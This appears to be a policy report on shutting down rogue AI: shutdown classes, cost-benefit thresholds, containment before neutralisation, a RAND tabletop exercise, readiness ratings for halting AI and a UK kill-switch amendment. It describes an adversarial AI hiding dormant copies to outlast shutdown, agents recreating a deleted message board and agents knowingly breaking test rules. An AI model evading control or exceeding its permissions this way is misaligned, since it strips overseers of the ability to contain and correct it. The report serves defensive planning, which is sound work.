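| 0 | One facility at most | Automatic kill switches, human approval at set points | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems |
| 1 | Groups of data centres, networks or robots | Emergency orders from regulators, splitting up national networks | Network shutdowns, denying the AI computing power |
| 2 | Widespread loss of essential infrastructure | Agreed shutdowns across several countries | Cutting power and production despite catastrophic damage |

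For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which stop a system automatically and are easy to reset. Stock exchanges halt trading this way when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when a safety reading goes out of range. A circuit breaker that fails should leave the system disconnected. He thinks circuit breakers are generally unsuitable for Class 2, because a false alarm could cut off food, water and medical care for billions of people.

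Against an adversary, he recommends that officials start with limited measures and add harsher ones as needed, with more senior people approving each step. He also recommends keeping every measure in place until officials have confirmed that it is safe to lift.

Gruetzemacher suggests using each class of shutdown only when the damage from the incident is about as great as the damage the shutdown would cause. This is a sensible starting point, but it leaves out the chance that the warning is wrong or that the shutdown fails. If p is the chance that the threat is real, e the share of the damage that a shutdown would prevent, D the damage without a shutdown and C the cost of the shutdown, then shutting down is worthwhile on average when

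$$p\,e\,D > C$$

Suppose a rogue AI would do £2 trillion of damage, and a shutdown would cost £200 billion and prevent half of it. Leaders should order the shutdown if they think the threat is more than 20% likely to be real. If preparation cut the cost of the shutdown to £50 billion, that threshold would fall to 5%. Gruetzemacher argues for such preparation, including securing supplies of food, medicine and power, because leaders are more likely to order a shutdown that people can survive.

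He also proposes that autonomous robots should need regular permission from a system under human control, with the check built into their hardware. This would deliberately give the robots a shared dependency, so withholding permission would stop all of them, including those nobody had found. But it would also give the robots' owners a single point of failure, which an attacker could exploit.

### Why containment has to outlast the threat

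Containment stops an AI from acting or spreading, while neutralisation removes the threat. In Gruetzemacher's framework, responders must neutralise the AI before lifting containment. Otherwise, the AI regains whatever it had before and is almost as dangerous as it was originally. An adversarial AI could hide dormant copies on household devices and reactivate them when news reports showed that the shutdown was ending. OpenAI saw a small version of this problem when its agents replaced a message board that staff had deleted.

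Officials could make waiting less harmful by replacing one form of containment with another. For example, if they had cut the power, they could disconnect the networks before restoring it. Hospitals would then have electricity, but the AI's copies could not communicate. Gruetzemacher also suggests restarting computers in a restricted "safe mode" until someone has checked them. He thinks hunter/killer AI may be more useful at this stage than during the emergency, because such AI can't quickly cut off what the rogue AI needs.

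The only sure method he identifies is to leave some or all of the containment in place indefinitely. Replacing the network and computing hardware would be almost as sure. He considers both unlikely unless the AI had already done almost unimaginable damage. Each extra day of searching for dormant copies means another day without power or networks, so officials would face great pressure to stop early.

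### Accident or adversary?

To use the framework, officials must know which kind of incident is under way, but Gruetzemacher acknowledges that it doesn't explain how to tell. If they mistake an adversary for an accident, they may reset the systems too soon and let the AI escape again. If they make the opposite mistake, they may leave people without power for weeks to guard against an AI that was never resisting.

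Some incidents fit both the accidental and the adversarial descriptions. Nobody planned the attack on Hugging Face, and under the framework, unplanned coordination between AI systems is accidental. But individual agents knowingly broke the rules of their test, which looks adversarial.

For small shutdowns, the initial response could be the same in both cases. An automatic stop could trigger whatever the cause, and staff could treat the AI as an adversary until they had evidence that restarting it was safe. At Class 0, a company might lose a few days' work. At Class 2, the losses while waiting for that evidence could be enormous, so officials would need a much better idea of the cause before starting the shutdown.

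### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes what happened when a RAND team that included Vermeer put people in this position. Participants played senior members of the US National Security Council, led by a facilitator playing the national security adviser. They had two hours to recommend a response to a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future.

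In the first turn, a huge cyberattack hit vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, a week later, participants learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack, were spreading around the world and had begun taking over factories.

RAND ran the exercise four times over two months, starting in spring 2025, with different participants each time and small changes to the scenario. About a third of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

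What the participants wanted to do depended largely on who they thought was behind the attack.

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move forces to head off Chinese action elsewhere, such as around Taiwan |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| A rogue AI | Work quickly with China to lock down networks |

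The United States could hardly prepare to fight China and ask for its help at the same time. Participants therefore wanted a faster way to trace attacks and find out whether an AI had acted by accident or on purpose. They also looked for "no-regret" measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the defences of essential infrastructure, isolating data centres that the attacker might have entered, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

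All four groups doubted that the United States could carry out a large-scale shutdown of its robots, vehicles and automated infrastructure. They wanted to switch off the most dangerous systems and leave the others running, but they didn't know which were most at risk or how to reach the companies that controlled them. Some participants suggested physical switches, since a hacked machine might not respond to a shutdown command sent over a network. Others worried that letting the government switch off so many products could threaten security and civil rights.

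In the second turn, participants were unsure how to attack the rogue AI. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. One group noted that the AI had probably compromised the telephone and internet systems they would need to coordinate any response. Groups also disagreed over whether to encourage the public to destroy suspicious machines, because people might wreck equipment the country needed.

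The exercise shows what informed people would look for in such a crisis, but not whether their choices would work. Participants also learned halfway through who was responsible, which removed the main uncertainty. In a real incident, leaders might have to decide on a shutdown while still unsure whether they were facing China, criminals or an AI.

### Local shutdowns and advance preparation

Isolating a data centre does far less damage than any of Vermeer's global options, and officials can reverse it if they are wrong. Disconnecting it from outside networks is often better than cutting its power, because backup generators may keep the computers running, and once the computers do lose power, investigators may lose evidence held in working memory. Disconnection takes effect at once, but the data centre's other customers still lose their service.

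Local measures only reach units whose locations the defender knows. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) consider it fairly straightforward to shut down AI that runs only in data centres, but they are unsure whether anyone could shut it down if it had spread to large numbers of personal computers.

Barnett and his coauthors, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want governments to build the capacity to stop dangerous AI before they need it. They rated how ready the technology is, from "low" (no working prototype) to "high" (no technical obstacles).

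| Capacity | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Tracking shipments of AI chips | High |
| Inspecting data centres | High |
| Monitoring or restricting computing at data centres, including with kill switches on chips | High |
| Moving AI computing into a small number of registered data centres | Medium |
| Using chips that can prove where they are | Low |
| Monitoring or restricting consumer computers | Low |

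These ratings are preliminary and don't measure political support, but they suggest that governments could prepare to shut down data centres much sooner than they could deal with home computers. Moving AI into fewer data centres would help defenders find it, but an accident or attack at one would affect more legitimate users.

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or the AI systems in them. According to Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026), he told MPs on 2 June that there was "no big red button" for a dangerous data centre. Computer Weekly reported that Control AI, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, backed the proposal.

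The amendment's text, in *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026), deals with several problems that troubled the players in RAND's exercise. Data centres would have to install shutdown equipment, set up secure communications with the government and hold regular drills. The minister could act on reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to a compromise posing a catastrophic risk. This would apply whether or not the system was acting autonomously, so officials would not first have to settle who was behind the compromise. Before reopening, a data centre would have to report what had happened and take steps to prevent a recurrence. This follows Gruetzemacher's rule of neutralising the threat before lifting containment, although a copy of the AI system could still survive elsewhere.

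The amendment also has safeguards. The minister would have to explain each shutdown order to Parliament within seven days. If officials themselves closed a company's premises or switched off its systems, the company could go to the High Court, which could cancel requirements or award compensation.

The government opposed a similar amendment in the House of Lords, saying that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off", according to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. A BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) says the government's reason was that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if it was still available elsewhere. This objection is strong if copies are already running in other countries, but much weaker if the AI is attacking British hospitals from a data centre in Britain, where a shutdown could stop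 the attack even if the model remained available abroad.

In October, the government proposed its own changes to the bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes an amendment meant to help the government understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that a new clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Such powers could help officials trace an attack to its source, but to stop it quickly they would still need equipment at the data centre and staff who had practised using it.
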